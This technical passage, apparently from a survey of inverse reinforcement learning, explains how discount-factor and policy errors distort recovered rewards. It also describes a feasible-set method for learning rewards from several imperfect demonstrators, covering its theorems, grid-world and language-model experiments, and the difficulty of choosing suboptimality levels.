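$$(\gamma-\hat\gamma)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

In the example, the top score in the cold room is 200, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the reward of actions that lead there by 2, which is more than the penalty of 1 for a wrong choice. With the doubled warmth reward, the top scores are 2 and 4, and the same error changes the reward by at most 0.04. Preferring small rewards therefore gives some protection against such errors in both strategies. The protection is weaker when the discount factor is close to 1, because scores can then be large even if rewards are small.

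Reward search tests every candidate with the wrong discount factor, so it accepts the same wrong set of rewards. Score-first methods have an advantage when the observer's model of the environment is wrong, because they can use recorded transitions instead. This doesn't help if the expert misunderstands the environment, because it then planned with transitions that differ from the real ones.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule is continuous, so that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, then arbitrarily similar policies can come from rewards with nearly opposite rankings. In the two rooms, a soft expert with $\sigma=1$ and a reward of 0.01 for warmth takes the action that leads to the warm room 50.125 per cent of the time. If the reward of 0.01 is for cold instead, the expert takes that action 49.875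 per cent of the time. An observer would need roughly 640,000 choices to tell which room the expert prefers. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't solve the problem, since shaping can make a reward larger without changing the behaviour.

These are worst cases, and some do less harm than the distance suggests. An agent that mistakes a preference of 0.01 for its opposite loses only 0.01. Restricting the possible rewards can also help. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. But estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully before relying on them.

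### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer can also assume only a limit on how far the expert falls short of optimal, without modelling the expert's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, does this for several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. The observer sets a limit $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$ and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most their limit. The final set is therefore the intersection of the demonstrators' feasible reward sets.

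Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting states. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions. A reward $r$ remains in the set if some function $v$ satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)r(s,a)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\quad\text{for every }s,a.$$

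The second condition makes $v$ at least as large as the optimal value function, so the first condition limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of optimal. Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a linear program can search for rewards without solving a separate forward problem for each candidate.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of compatible rewards. It always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on state-action pairs that the others never visited, and its declared level of suboptimality is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs they did visit. This is because every earlier demonstrator is optimal under a reward that has the same positive value on all the pairs they visited and is zero elsewhere, but the new demonstrator falls short of optimal by more than its declared level.

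Two theorems bound how far a truly optimal expert, whom nobody has observed, could fall short under any reward left in the set. Both assume that the declared levels don't exclude the true reward. The first bound is

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\left\{\lVert d-d_E\rVert_1+\epsilon\right\},$$

where $d_E$ is the optimal expert's distribution of time and $(d,\epsilon)$ ranges over weighted averages of the demonstrators and their levels. An average of demonstrators falls short by at most the average of their levels. Replacing it with the optimal expert changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1. The bound is small only if some mixture of demonstrators is nearly optimal.

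The second theorem also covers demonstrators who are all poor but make different mistakes. Consider a wrong reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal expert falls short by more than $\delta$. The theorem requires a demonstrator and a reward $r'$ that fits the optimal expert, such that:

- the demonstrator's shortfall under $r'$ is at most its declared level, and within $\delta$ of it;
- changing the reward from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ helps the optimal expert more than it helps the demonstrator.

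The demonstrator's shortfall under $\tilde r$ is then the sum of three parts: the optimal expert's own shortfall, which exceeds $\delta$; the extra benefit to the expert, which is positive; and the demonstrator's shortfall under $r'$, which is at least $\epsilon_k-\delta$. The total exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so the observer rejects $\tilde r$. If this holds for every such wrong reward, the bound is $\delta$.

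Neither theorem rules out a constant reward, under which every demonstrator is optimal. To choose a useful reward from the set, the researchers maximise the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a deliberately bad baseline policy.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, so the twentieth knew them all and was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different for each. The researchers compared the method with a maximum-entropy baseline on 20 random maps, using 100 trajectories per demonstrator. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward.

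| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy fits the demonstrators' pooled behaviour, so a mistake that most of them make looks like a preference. Intersecting the demonstrators' sets of compatible rewards removes any that conflict with the behaviour of the one demonstrator who knows about a portal, even if the others' behaviour would allow them. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on the measure itself, so the result also depends on the rule for choosing a reward from the set.

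The second experiment trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model then had to score a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The method averaged 70.2 per cent across the different numbers of demonstrators, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Part of this lead may come from the baseline answers, which had "unknown" in place of every tool and so gave the feasible-set method direct evidence that this word was bad.

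### Where the declared levels would come from

A declared level is a claim about how well the expert does under a reward that the observer doesn't know. Suppose the expert in the two rooms errs a fifth of the time and starts in the cold room, and the true reward is 0.5 in the warm room and 0 in the cold room, whatever the action, which sums to 1 over the four state-action pairs. The expert's actual shortfall is then 0.05.

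| Declared level | Largest lead allowed for warmth | Largest lead allowed for cold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A level of 0.2 rules out nothing, while a level of 0.02 rules out the true reward, which has a lead of 0.5. A constant reward always passes, so the set of passing rewards is never empty, and the observer gets no warning that the true reward has been ruled out.

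Both experiments used a level of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one that knew all 20 portals. When the levels are unknown, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests starting with loose levels and tightening them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. But measuring performance requires an independent way to recognise good behaviour, and a constant reward satisfies the constraints at every level.

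Comparisons between demonstrators may be easier to obtain. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by some margin adds another linear constraint, and any positive margin excludes constant rewards. Someone still has to judge which demonstrator did better, and that judgement is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable.
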